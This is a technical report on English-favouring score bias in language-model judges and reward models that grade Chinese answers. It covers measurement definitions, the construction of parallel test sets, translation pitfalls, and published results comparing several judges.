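# English-favouring score bias in language-model judges of Chinese answers

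## What it means for a judge to favour English

A judge favours English when it rates an English answer above a Chinese answer that is just as good. The judges in this report are language models, which now do much of the marking that people used to do. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, gives the usual reasons for the change: human marking is expensive, slow and hard to repeat every time a model or prompt changes. Developers use the scores to rank models on benchmarks, choose training texts and steer models during training, so a judge that favours one language can distort all three.

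Researchers have not settled whether judges favour English. Published results differ even on the direction of the bias, partly because researchers use "language bias" for several different measurements.

### Judges and reward models

A *judge* is a general language model prompted to grade. The prompt contains the question, the answer and some instructions, and the model returns its verdict as text. A *reward model* is trained specifically to grade, and it takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. *Evaluator* covers both. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four judges and four reward models on the same material. The judges received a written marking scheme and returned a grade from 1 to 5. The reward models received only the question and answer, formatted as a conversation, and returned numbers on scales that differed from model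 to model.

Those evaluators all scored one answer at a time, which is called *pointwise scoring*. In *pairwise judging*, the evaluator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) contains a typical prompt, with a few rules for what makes a good answer, followed by the question, the two answers, and a request for a one-sentence comparison and a verdict of "answer1", "answer2" or "tie". Some prompts don't allow ties. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines pairwise ranking as a choice between exactly two outcomes, so a judge must pick a winner even when the answers are equal. Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, so careful experimenters run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A reward model has no separate pairwise mode,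 so the experimenter uses it to score both answers and picks the one with the higher score.

Pairwise judging works well for collecting preferences, but pointwise scoring is better suited to tasks that need an absolute verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematics, gives rubric-based grading and educational feedback as examples of such tasks. Comparing a student's proof with a classmate's cannot show how many marks it earned.

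### How a reward model learns its scores

Reward models learn from comparisons, even though the numbers they put out look absolute. Annotators read two answers to one question and mark the better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built a public set of over 40,000 such comparisons at NVIDIA; they collected at least three opinions on each pair and kept the three that agreed best. Training then usually fits the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests:

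$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chance that an annotator prefers $A$ depends only on how far its score exceeds $B$'s. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

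Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given question changes none of the predicted preferences. The comparisons therefore determine only how answers to the same question score relative to one another, which is why the textbook warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, encountered this problem in production with a reward model trained on 221,866 comparisons for a Chinese chatbot. Its scores varied so much between prompts and tasks that a high score didn't reliably indicate a good answer unless one knew which prompt it belonged to.

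The same gap in the data can occur between languages. Suppose a training set contains only pairs of Chinese answers to Chinese questions and pairs of English answers to English questions, so no Chinese answer is compared with an English one. A reward model could score every Chinese answer two points lower, or two points higher, and the formula would fit the data equally well. Whatever difference the model ends up with is a by-product of training and does not come from the annotators' preferences.

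### Where English and Chinese scores meet

Such a difference is harmless as long as Chinese answers compete only with Chinese answers. The plainest case where they do not is a single pass mark. A team that filters a multilingual training set might keep every text above 7 out of 10; a safety filter might block every answer below some cut-off. Zhou, Resck and colleagues note that practitioners usually choose one global cut-off to hit a target acceptance rate and then apply it broadly. If the evaluator puts Chinese answers one point below their English equivalents, a Chinese text has to be one point better to get in. (Separate pass marks for each language are the obvious remedy, with difficulties of their own.)

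On a leaderboard that pools languages, a constant scoring advantage for English does not change the ranking if every model answers the same Chinese questions in Chinese and the same English questions in English, because every model's average moves by the same amount. The advantage distorts the ranking when models answer the same questions in different languages. If two equally good models answer 1,000 Chinese questions, one entirely in Chinese and the other slipping into English on 300, a one-point advantage for English puts the second model 0.3 points ahead on average.

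Chinese and English answers can also be compared during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an evaluator or an automatic check rewards them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A constant score difference between languages cancels out if the whole group is in Chinese, just as the added 5 did in the Bradley–Terry formula. But if some of the answers are in English, the difference remains, and the model is rewarded for switching to English.

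Models sometimes switch languages during training. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on a reasoning model, records that preliminary runs without language constraints often produced outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. In an experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model kept to one language less and less as training went on, unless the reward included a term for language consistency. Answers in different languages can therefore end up competing for the same reward. Neither observation is evidence that an evaluator favoured English, since mathematics and coding rewards can credit a correct result whatever the language around it.

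*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of Indian languages, compared answers to the same prompt in different scripts. Those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. The answers were not translations of one another, so the figure combines any effect of script with differences in quality.

### Score offset, English preference and accuracy gap

The *score offset* is the average difference in pointwise score between *parallel answers*, which are versions of one answer in two languages meant to match in content and quality. Zhou, Resck and colleagues write a score as the sum of a part for the content, a part for how unpredictable the text is to the model, a baseline for the language, and noise. The content part cancels between parallel answers, so the offset is the average difference in the sum of the other three parts.

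*English preference* is the extent to which a judge comparing an English answer with one in another language picks the English answer more often than quality warrants. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Fairness or Fluency?* on questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. They take the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is in English and subtract its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language. A judge with accuracies of 90% and 70% has an English preference of 20 percentage points. If the correct answer is in English half the time, that judge picks English in 60% of comparisons when it should do so in 50%. Yin uses a different test, in which the judge compares an answer with a translation of the same answer and should call a tie.

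The *accuracy gap* is how much more often an evaluator correctly ranks pairs of answers in English than the same pairs in Chinese. It measures competence, and the evaluator doesn't have to compare an English answer with a Chinese one. A teacher with weak Chinese might confuse good and bad Chinese essays without marking the Chinese ones lower overall.

An invented example shows how the quantities can differ. A user asks 为什么在高山上米饭煮不熟？ ("Why won't rice cook through on a high mountain?") and adds that a reply in English is just as welcome. The correct answer in Chinese is 高山上气压低，水不到100℃就沸腾了, and in English "Air pressure is low on a high mountain, so water boils below 100 °C." A wrong answer, also given in both languages, blames the cold air around the pot. Three imaginary judges score all four texts out of ten. Separately, each judge compares the two versions of the correct answer.

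| | Correct, English | Wrong, English | Correct, Chinese | Wrong, Chinese | Correct English against correct Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 | Tie |
| Judge B | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | English wins |
| Judge C | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Tie |

Judge A has a score offset of one point and nothing else. It puts the correct answer above the wrong one in both languages and calls the translations equal. Judge B gives identical marks in the two languages and still picks English when it has to compare, which is possible because the comparison uses a different prompt and need not agree with the marks. Judge C gives Chinese the same average as English, 6 points, and shows no preference between the translations, but it ranks the two Chinese answers the wrong way round. (All three quantities are averages over many questions, so a real judge would need far more than one.)

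A developer who checked only Judge A's rankings would find them perfect in both languages and miss the offset. Zhou, Resck and colleagues compare this to restaurant ratings. A score of 3.5 stars on the Japanese site Tabelog often marks a top restaurant, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary, even if both sites would rank two restaurants in the same order.

A reward model's comparisons follow from its scores, so if A were a reward model, it would prefer the English version (8) to its translation (7) every time. Yet the measure of Zhou, Luo and colleagues would show no English preference. The correct Chinese answer (7) beats the wrong English one (4), and the correct English answer (8) beats the wrong Chinese one (3), so accuracy is 100% either way. The one-point offset is too small to overturn a four-point difference in quality. A test that compares right and wrong answers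 can therefore miss a slight preference for English that a test comparing translations would detect.

### When the English answer deserves a lower mark

The user in the rice example welcomed either language, but most users do not say so. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) assumes that users normally expect a reply in the language they wrote in. It counts departures from that language as errors, from a whole reply in the wrong language to a single stray word. A user who asks in Chinese and gets an answer in English is usually worse served and may be unable to read it, so a fair judge can take marks off.

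People who build evaluators often deliberately penalise answers that use an unexpected language or mix languages. Wang and colleagues told the annotators of their multilingual data, 30.2% of it Chinese, to penalise replies outside the expected language, which is normally the language of the prompt. Hou and colleagues counted an unexpected mixture of Chinese and English against an answer's helpfulness. In the judge prompt from *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding*, the first rule for a good answer is that it should be in the language of the instruction. Mistral added 0.1 to the reward whenever the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in one language. In the DeepSeek experiment, a similar term slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark, but *DeepSeek-R1* defends the term because people prefer the more readable output. When annotators apply such a rule to a Chinese and an English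 answer to the same Chinese question, the comparison teaches a reward model to prefer the Chinese answer.

The judge prompt makes an exception to the penalty when a user asks in Chinese for something in English, such as a cover letter. Mixed-language answers are not always mistakes, either. Chinese programmers write sentences such as 把这个 PR merge 到 main 分支 ("merge this PR into the main branch") and regard them as ordinary Chinese. Marchisio and colleagues distinguish this natural switching from confusion, and designed their check for stray English words to avoid flagging ordinary borrowings such as the acronym "AI".

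Bias is the difference between a judge's scores for otherwise equal English and Chinese answers that remains after accounting for any justified language penalty, so raw scores can hide it. Suppose an English reply to a Chinese question deserves to lose two points for its language, but the judge takes off only half a point. The Chinese answer still scores higher, so the judge appears to favour Chinese, even though it scored the English reply 1.5 points too high. A judge that took off the full two points would have no bias.

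Nobody knows to the half point how large the penalty should be, so a researcher who wants to measure bias has to make language irrelevant. One way is to have the user accept either language, as in the rice example. Another is to translate the question along with the answers, so that each answer matches its question. Yin did this for the English and Chinese rankings. Zhou, Resck and colleagues did too, and also gave their judges a marking scheme in each language. Translating the question removes the reason for a penalty, but a difference in score could then come from the language of the answer, the question or, in the second study, the marking scheme, because these all change together.

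## Building a set of parallel Chinese and English answers

A test of language bias needs Chinese and English answers that differ only in language. Translation also changes an answer's wording and length, and occasionally its correctness. A tester who overlooks such a change will attribute the translator's mistake to the judge.

### Choosing items with known labels

Each item starts as a question with two answers, where people have already established which answer is better. The test needs both answers. In the rice example, a tester who used only correct answers would conclude that Judge C favours English by three points, and one who used only wrong answers would conclude that it favours Chinese by three. Only a set with both kinds reveals that the judge's fault is in ranking the Chinese answers.

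Three existing sets offer such items in both languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is a translation of RewardBench, a standard English test for reward models that pairs each prompt with one preferred and one rejected response. MMMLU is a translation of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues drew their correct and incorrect answers from it. The third set is LLMBar, which Yin translated for a test protocol called Judge-LS. Each LLMBar item is an instruction with two responses, one of which objectively follows the instruction better.

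| Set | Size | Kind of answer | Source of the Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench | About 2,870 pairs per language | Chat, safety and reasoning responses | Google Translate, then human evaluation and filtering |
| MMMLU | 14,042 questions in 57 subjects | Exam options | Professional translators |
| LLMBar in Judge-LS | 419 pairs, 319 of them adversarial | Responses to instructions | The OpenAI model gpt-4.1-mini |

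Results on M-RewardBench concern machine-translated Chinese. Gureja and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that they used Google Translate, had people evaluate the output, and removed items with several translation errors or with concepts too specific to English. They list the lack of a comparison with human translations among their study's limitations. Zhou, Resck and colleagues, whose score comparisons rest on M-RewardBench, describe it as the work of professional human translators, but Gureja and colleagues' account is the one to believe because they built it.

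MMMLU has clear-cut labels and the most careful translation, but its exam options are often only a few words long, and a bare number is the same in both languages. It therefore can't show how a judge treats a paragraph of advice. M-RewardBench is closer to what chatbots produce, but its labels are less reliable. Gureja and colleagues found cases in which the preferred answer in English was not the one people preferred in another language, so a label can change even when the translation is faultless. LLMBar is the best compromise for a first test because it has full responses and objective labels, but it is small.

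### Keeping the errors in the worse answer

Yin told gpt-4.1-mini to preserve every factual, mathematical, formatting and instruction-following error. The order is necessary because a translator who knows the subject can correct a slip without noticing. An invented item shows the damage:

| | English | Faithful Chinese | Chinese with the error repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How high is Mount Everest? | 珠穆朗玛峰有多高？ | 珠穆朗玛峰有多高？ |
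| Better answer | It is 8,849 metres above sea level. | 海拔8849米。 | 海拔8849米。 |
| Worse answer | It is 8,849 feet above sea level. | 海拔8849英尺。 | 海拔8849米。 |

The worse English answer has the right number but the wrong unit (8,849 feet is only about 2,700 metres). A translator who has seen 8849米 many times writes 米, "metres", out of habit. The two Chinese answers are then identical, but the label still ranks one above the other. A judge that has to pick a winner will agree with the label half the time by chance. If 5% of the items have this translation error, a judge that would otherwise make no mistakes scores 100% in English and 97.5% in Chinese, a 2.5-point accuracy gap caused entirely by the translation.

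In pointwise scoring, the same repair makes the judge look generous to Chinese, because it rightly gives the repaired Chinese answer full marks and the English original a low mark. One translation error can therefore make a judge look either less competent in Chinese or more lenient towards it, depending on the scoring method. Researchers have reported both patterns, so the quality of their translations matters.

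### Making a realistic mixed-language version

For the third version of each item, Yin asked for natural switching between Chinese and English, with task terms, names and technical terms left in English where appropriate. Some items suit this better than others. A programmer might write 用 pandas 的 merge 函数把两个表按 id 合并 ("use the merge function in pandas to join the two tables on id"), but hardly anyone would write "Mount Everest 海拔 8849 metres". A judge may mark down the second sentence because it is odd prose, and the tester would then mistake this for a bias against mixing languages.

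Yin converted all 419 items, so some of the mixed-language versions are probably unnatural. It would be safer to convert only items where bilingual speakers would switch languages, and to have a few such speakers read the results.

### Auditing the translations

Yin's audit used a program to check that every item had an instruction and two responses in all three versions. The program also flagged empty fields, severe shortening and large changes in how many numbers a text contained. It flagged 19 items, or 4.5%. Yin kept them in the main analysis, and repeating the analysis without them slightly lowered the rate of changed verdicts. Another item, a vocabulary quiz full of nested quotation marks, repeatedly broke the output format, so Yin repaired it by hand.

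Such checks take little effort and are worth running, but they test form rather than meaning. They can flag a correct conversion from miles to kilometres, yet they pass the Everest repair because it keeps the number and barely changes the length. A program could also compare units, negations and names.

Length needs a separate check because some judges favour longer answers. Comparing character or token counts across languages is not very informative, since the same content takes a different number of each in Chinese and English. It is more useful to compare the length ratio between the better and worse answers in each language. If the better English answer is one and a half times as long as the worse one, the Chinese answers should have roughly the same ratio.

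### Having bilingual people check a sample

Only people who read both languages can confirm that the preference labels still hold after translation. Gureja and colleagues showed native speakers a translated prompt with its two responses in random order, asked which they preferred, and compared the choice with the original label. After refinement, agreement rose from 84.1% to 94.2% in Hindi, from 86.7% to 95.3% in Indonesian, and from 80.0% to 98.0% in Spanish.

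The later figures somewhat overstate the quality of the translations. Most disagreements came from annotators who had preferred a helpful but harmful reply to a refusal, and the researchers resolved these by discussing them with the annotators and updating the labels. The check did not cover Chinese, and Yin did no bilingual check, so neither study shows how many of its Chinese labels remained valid after translation.

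A checker of a new set should first choose the better Chinese answer without seeing the label, then compare the Chinese with the English to confirm that it keeps every error and adds no new ones. By a standard rule of thumb, if $n$ randomly chosen items contain no faults, the fault rate in the whole set is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If 100 items are checked and none has a fault, the rate could still be about 3%, which could produce an accuracy gap of 1.5 points in the example above. With only 419 items, it makes sense to check them all.

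### Including answers first written in Chinese

RewardBench, MMLU and LLMBar were originally written in English, so all the answers in their Chinese versions are translations. A judge that gives higher scores to *translationese*, the wording typical of translations, would therefore appear to favour Chinese.

The remedy is a second batch of items that began in Chinese and that the tester translates into English. Let $L$ be the advantage a judge gives to English, and $T$ the bonus it gives to translated text in either language. The average English score minus the average Chinese score is then

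$$d_{\text{English first}} = L - T, \qquad d_{\text{Chinese first}} = L + T,$$

so $L$ is the average of the two differences and $T$ is half the gap between them. Suppose the English-first batch gives −0.2 and the Chinese-first batch gives +0.6. The judge favours English by 0.2 points and translations by 0.4. A tester with only the English-first batch would have reported a slight preference for Chinese. (The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same in both languages and that the two batches are otherwise alike.)

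*MM-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for evaluators in 18 languages, including Chinese, is one possible source of such items because it prioritises material from native speakers. Its items are not parallel, so the tester would have to make the English versions.

### How far judges reward translationese

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, looked for the translation bonus within single languages. Their judges chose between a human reference and a machine version of it, produced by back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back again. They kept the two versions within 5% of each other in length, presented each pair in both orders, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. Their measure, bias severity, is the share of the remaining verdicts that went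 to the machine version:

$$S_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{consistent verdicts for the machine version}}{\text{all consistent verdicts}}$$

In the "parallel" setting, both versions are correct. In the "perturbed" setting, the machine version also contains an error, so choosing it is clearly wrong. The researchers first tested GPT-4o on reading-comprehension material in 30 languages, with 200 items per language. The bias was minimal in languages with plentiful training data, including Chinese, and much higher in languages with little training data.

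The detailed results all come from the perturbed setting. On open-ended questions from the Aya dataset, the base model chose the faulty version in 7.2% of consistent verdicts in Simplified Chinese, compared with 4.5% in English and 47.2% in Yoruba.

The Chinese examples in the paper raise a doubt about what that 7.2% measures. In the parallel example, on the nutritional value of oil, the human answer opens with 油是脂肪的重要来源 ("oil is an important source of fat") and the machine version with the stiffer, more literary 油脂乃脂肪主来源. In the perturbed example, the faulty answer matches the human one word for word until the last clause, which changes a warning against too much fat into advice to promote fat intake. It contains no translationese, so a judge that picks it has missed an error. Some of the "human" references are themselves good translations. The evidence that judges reward translated Chinese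 is therefore weak, and the effect is probably small. It could still matter in a tie probe, where a judge compares an answer with its own translation and a few decisive verdicts determine the result.

Zhang and colleagues linked the bias to two properties of the machine versions that judges preferred. The model's internal representations of these versions are closer to those of English text, and the model can predict them more easily from an English version. The researchers then trained a judge, DIBJudge, to disregard both properties. It turns its input into two representations: $Z_r$, on which it bases its verdict, and $Z_b$, which is used only during training to collect the unwanted properties. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms, which penalise wrong verdicts, limit how much information $Z_r$ can carry, make $Z_b$ capture the unwanted properties, and penalise correlation between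 the two representations.

On the Chinese Aya items, DIBJudge lowered the severity from 7.2% to 3.5%, whereas it was 8.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. DIBJudge also became more accurate on M-RewardBench. Given the perturbed examples, part of the Chinese improvement may come from better error-spotting rather than indifference to translationese.

### How much the translator matters

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing only the translator affects judges' accuracy. The judges compared two answers to a question about an image, and the researchers translated the questions and answers from English into 24 other languages. With Gemini-3-Pro as translator, the judge Qwen3-VL-32B picked the better answer 68.8% of the time, averaged over all 25 languages. Its accuracy fell to 64.4% with the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash and to 58.1% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These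 averages don't show how much accuracy fell in Chinese, where the drop may well have been smaller than in languages with little training data.

The judges ranked in the same order under all three translators, and Laskar and colleagues conclude that their cross-language trends reflect real behaviour. This is convincing evidence about which judge is best, but much less convincing about the size of a language gap, because the English items need no translation and any harm from translation affects only the other language's scores. With the best translator, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.9% in English and 62.6% in Chinese. A translator effect even a tenth as large as the one above would be serious next to that 0.3-point gap. Gureja and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in text-only tests, where replacing a weaker translation system with Google Translate raised accuracy by 1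 to 3 points.

Automatic quality scores offer limited protection against unfaithful translations. Laskar and colleagues had a person inspect translations that scored below 0.75 on two such measures, and retranslated or removed the bad ones. The repaired Everest answer would almost certainly pass, since it differs from a faithful translation by a single word. A tester can learn more by translating part of the set with a second system and reporting both results. The translator should also not be one of the judges. Yin used gpt-4.1-mini as both translator and judge, and since models can favour their own writing, it may have scored the Chinese versions higher simply because it had written them.

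### Combining question and answer languages

Once every question and answer exists in both languages, the tester can separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's language, which both change when a whole item is translated. The scores below are invented averages for one judge, with the grading instructions kept in one language.

| Question | Answer | Score | What the cell isolates |
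|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 8.0 | The baseline |
| English | Chinese | 6.0 | A change of answer language, plus any penalty for replying in another language than the question |
| Chinese | English | 6.5 | A change of question language, plus any such penalty |
| Chinese | Chinese | 7.5 | A change of both languages, with no such penalty |

Write $s_{EC}$ for the score of a Chinese answer to an English question, and so on. The effect of the answer's language is the average advantage of English answers over the two question languages:

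$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{EE}-s_{EC})+(s_{CE}-s_{CC})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2.0+(-1.0)\big] = 0.5$$

English answers gain half a point. The same calculation for the question's language gives $\tfrac{1}{2}[(8.0-6.5)+(6.0-7.5)] = 0$. Replying in the language of the question adds $\tfrac{1}{2}[2.0-(-1.0)] = 1.5$ points. A tester who used only the first and last rows would also find a difference of 0.5, but could not tell whether it came from the language of the question or of the answer. Averaging removes the penalty for replying in the other language only if an English reply to a Chinese question deserves the same penalty as a Chinese reply to an English one. If one deserves a larger penalty, half the difference is counted as an effect of the answer's language.

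Zhou, Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to pairwise judging. They work out the English preference once with English questions and once with questions in the other language, and the average of the two is their answer effect. (For their tests with both answers in one language, the printed formulas for the question effect and the answer effect are swapped, and readers should follow the definitions in words.)

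A full pairwise design also includes pairs of answers in the same language. The question, the better answer and the worse answer can each be in either language, which makes eight comparisons per item, or sixteen with the answers in both orders. For LLMBar, that is 6,704 verdicts per judge, twice as many as Yin collected. This total excludes tie probes, which Yin built only from the better answers because translation can easily alter an error. Once bilingual readers have confirmed that the errors survived translation, the worse answers can be used as well.

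## Comparing an English and a Chinese answer side by side

The most direct way to test for a preference for English is to show a judge an English and a Chinese answer to the same question and ask which is better. Two large studies from 2026 did this, with conflicting results. Most of the judges that Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested tended to prefer the English answer. The four judges that Yin tested usually declared a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese answer more often.

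### Setting up the comparison

As in any pairwise test, the judge should compare each pair in both orders, so that any tendency to pick the first answer cancels out. Zhou, Luo and colleagues did this for six of their seven judges. To save money, they ran GPT-5.1 in only one order, so its results may include some position bias.

Both studies told their judges to disregard language. The prompt in the first included the sentence "The answer language should not be one of the aspects you consider" and demanded a bare 1 or 2 in reply. Yin warned against favouring language, length, politeness or formatting unless directly relevant. Such an instruction takes away the judge's reason to penalise a reply in the wrong language. (Neither study tried its prompt without the instruction, so how much it helps is unknown.)

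In ordinary use, it can be right to tell the judge to penalise replies in the wrong language. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) describes a prompt that asked for a reply in Hungarian. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated a detailed English reply above a short Hungarian one, and the researchers changed the judge prompt to include such a penalty.

The tester also has to decide whether to allow ties and what counts as one. The judging prompt in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) is a good example to follow because it normally treats differences of style, grammar or paraphrase as ties, and translation produces those differences. Judges that are allowed to call ties still pick winners. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could call a tie on any of 7,000 ordinary pairs, but it almost always picked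 a winner. Yin's judges called ties in at most 4.8% of comparisons between a better and a worse answer, but in 82–98% of comparisons between an answer and its own translation.

### What a ten-point English preference means

The English preference that Zhou, Luo and colleagues measure is $a-c$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy when the English answer is right and $c$ its accuracy when the other answer is right. A judge that must pick a winner picks English in a share $a$ of the first group of comparisons and in a share $1-c$ of the second, where picking English is a mistake. If the groups are equally large, the overall share of English picks is

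$$p = \frac{a + (1-c)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a - c = 2p - 1.$$

A judge with accuracies of 90% and 80% therefore picks English in 55% of comparisons. Its English preference is 10 points, although only five picks in a hundred have moved from Chinese to English.

The formula also works with ties if each tie counts as half a correct verdict. The difference $a-c$ then equals the share of comparisons that English wins minus the share that Chinese wins. This difference is also meaningful for tie probes, where neither answer is wrong, so it puts both studies on the same scale.

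### Forced choices between exam answers

Zhou, Luo and colleagues built their comparisons from MMMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam. They kept the 11,478 questions whose options all contained words in every language, excluding those with options made up only of numbers or formulas. For each question, they used the correct option and, as the wrong answer, the next option in the list. For each of 14 languages, the judges compared an English answer with an answer in that language. The question could be in either language, and so could the correct answer.

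When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer in most languages. When the question was in the non-English language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B, a general multilingual model, almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the non-English one. The preference of Prometheus2-8x7B, an older judge, varied by language.

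M-Prometheus may simply favour whichever answer is in the question's language. Suppose a judge has an English preference of 12 points on English questions and −8 points on Chinese ones. The average, 2 points, is its general lean towards English, called the answer effect. Half the difference, 10 points, is its lean towards the language of the question. Both are faults, since the prompt ruled out language as a criterion, but only the answer effect is a bias towards English. The measured answer effect was mostly positive.

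Their question effect is the average change in accuracy when only the question's language switches between English and the other language. They conclude that the answer's language influences the preference more than the question's does. For Portuguese and French, every judge was more accurate with the question in that language than in English. They report a similar contrast when both answers are in the same language, but the formulas printed for that test are the swapped ones mentioned earlier, so the mixed-language comparisons are the safer evidence.

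None of these findings shows how strongly the judges prefer English in English–Chinese pairs. The written results summarise 14 languages together, including Swahili and Yoruba, in which the judges were least accurate. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were less accurate in Chinese than in the European languages but more accurate than in the African ones. The bias against Chinese may well be smaller than the bias against Yoruba, but the general finding that most judges favour English doesn't show whether it is.

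### Faulty options can imitate a preference

The Chinese version of MMMLU contains more faults than one would expect from a professional translation. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, audited 24 items in each of six languages and found major defects in 2 of the English items and as many as 10 in Chinese and Hindi. Most were mistranslated or corrupted options, such as fractions that had turned into dates.

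Such faults bias a forced-choice test towards English. Suppose 5% of the Chinese options are garbled, and a judge with no language preference always rejects them. It will pick English on all of those questions, which is wrong when the garbled option is the right answer and correct when it isn't, including on questions the judge would otherwise have got wrong. Together, these effects create an apparent English preference of exactly 5 points.

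The filter that Zhou, Luo and colleagues applied probably removed most of the broken fractions, because an option without words would have failed it in the other languages. It would not have caught mistranslated sentences or the world history questions, whose translated rows do not line up with the English ones. Yeom and colleagues dropped all the world history rows and any other rows whose answer letter differed between languages, 238 in total.

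If all those rows stayed in the forced-choice test, some Chinese answers belonged to a different question. This could raise the English preference by up to about 2 points on English questions and lower it by a similar amount on Chinese questions, where the English answer would be the mismatched one. The mistranslated options are a greater concern. An audit of 24 items is too small to estimate how much of the measured preference they explain, but a preference for English of only a few points on this dataset would not be convincing evidence of bias.

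### When the whole comparison changes language

In Yin's main test, each judge compared the better and worse answer to each of the 419 LLMBar questions in English, then in Chinese, then in mixed Chinese and English, always in both orders. The test never compared an English answer with a Chinese one. Including two tie probes per question, the four judges made 13,408 judgments. The test measures the accuracy gap and the *flip rate*, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the English verdict on the same pair in the same order. In the rice example, Judge C picks the correct answer in English and the wrong one in Chinese, which counts as one flip.

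| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixed | Flip rate, Chinese | Flip rate, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |

Every judge was most accurate in English, with a tie counted as half. Without the 19 items that the automatic audit had flagged, the flip rates still ranged from 9.1% to 13.8%. Earlier work had found the same kind of instability. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges struggle to give consistent verdicts on parallel inputs in different languages. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, cite that paper's figure for agreement across 25 languages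 as about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Translating the comparison into Chinese flipped 12.7% of verdicts on average, only slightly more than the 12.1% flipped by swapping the order of two English answers. Many flips probably come from pairs on which the judge is nearly undecided, so any change in presentation can alter the verdict. Paraphrasing each pair in English would be a better baseline than swapping the order, but Yin did not test this.

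The direction of the flips is more informative, because random inconsistency would change as many verdicts from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With ties counted as wrong, 14.1% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts changed between right and wrong when the items went from English to Chinese, and its accuracy fell by 6.2 points. So about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and only 4% from wrong to right. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives about 7% and 4%.

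Yin reports a significant fall in accuracy for every judge, but the significance test wrongly treats the two orders of each pair as independent. If the second order added no information, only half the flips would count, and DeepSeek's fall in Chinese would no longer be significant at the 5% level, though the falls for the other three judges would remain significant.

Faulty translations could also lower accuracy in Chinese, as in the Everest example, but the table suggests that they are not the whole explanation. If a judge has to guess on a share $f$ of the items, its accuracy falls by $f(A-0.5)$, where $A$ is its usual accuracy. Faulty items should therefore lower the best judge's accuracy the most, but DeepSeek was the best judge and its accuracy fell the least.

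Even if broken items caused the whole of DeepSeek's 2.7-point fall, they would make up about 6.7% of the set, and they would cost GPT-4.1 mini only 1.9 of the 6.0 points it lost. The remaining 4 points or so look like a real weakness in judging Chinese. (The calculation assumes that the broken items are otherwise typical, and it ignores sampling error.)

The judges changed some verdicts even when their accuracy was high. On LLMBar's 100 non-adversarial items, they averaged 92.7% accuracy in English and 87.9% in Chinese, yet 12.9% of their verdicts changed. On the worst subset, which contained adversarial answers that were plausible but subtly wrong, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.9%, and 16.5% of verdicts changed.

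### Position bias grows outside English

*Position inconsistency* is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. It was lowest in English and highest in mixed text for all four judges.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6% | 15.3% | 18.4% |
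| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| Average | 12.1% | 14.9% | 18.1% |

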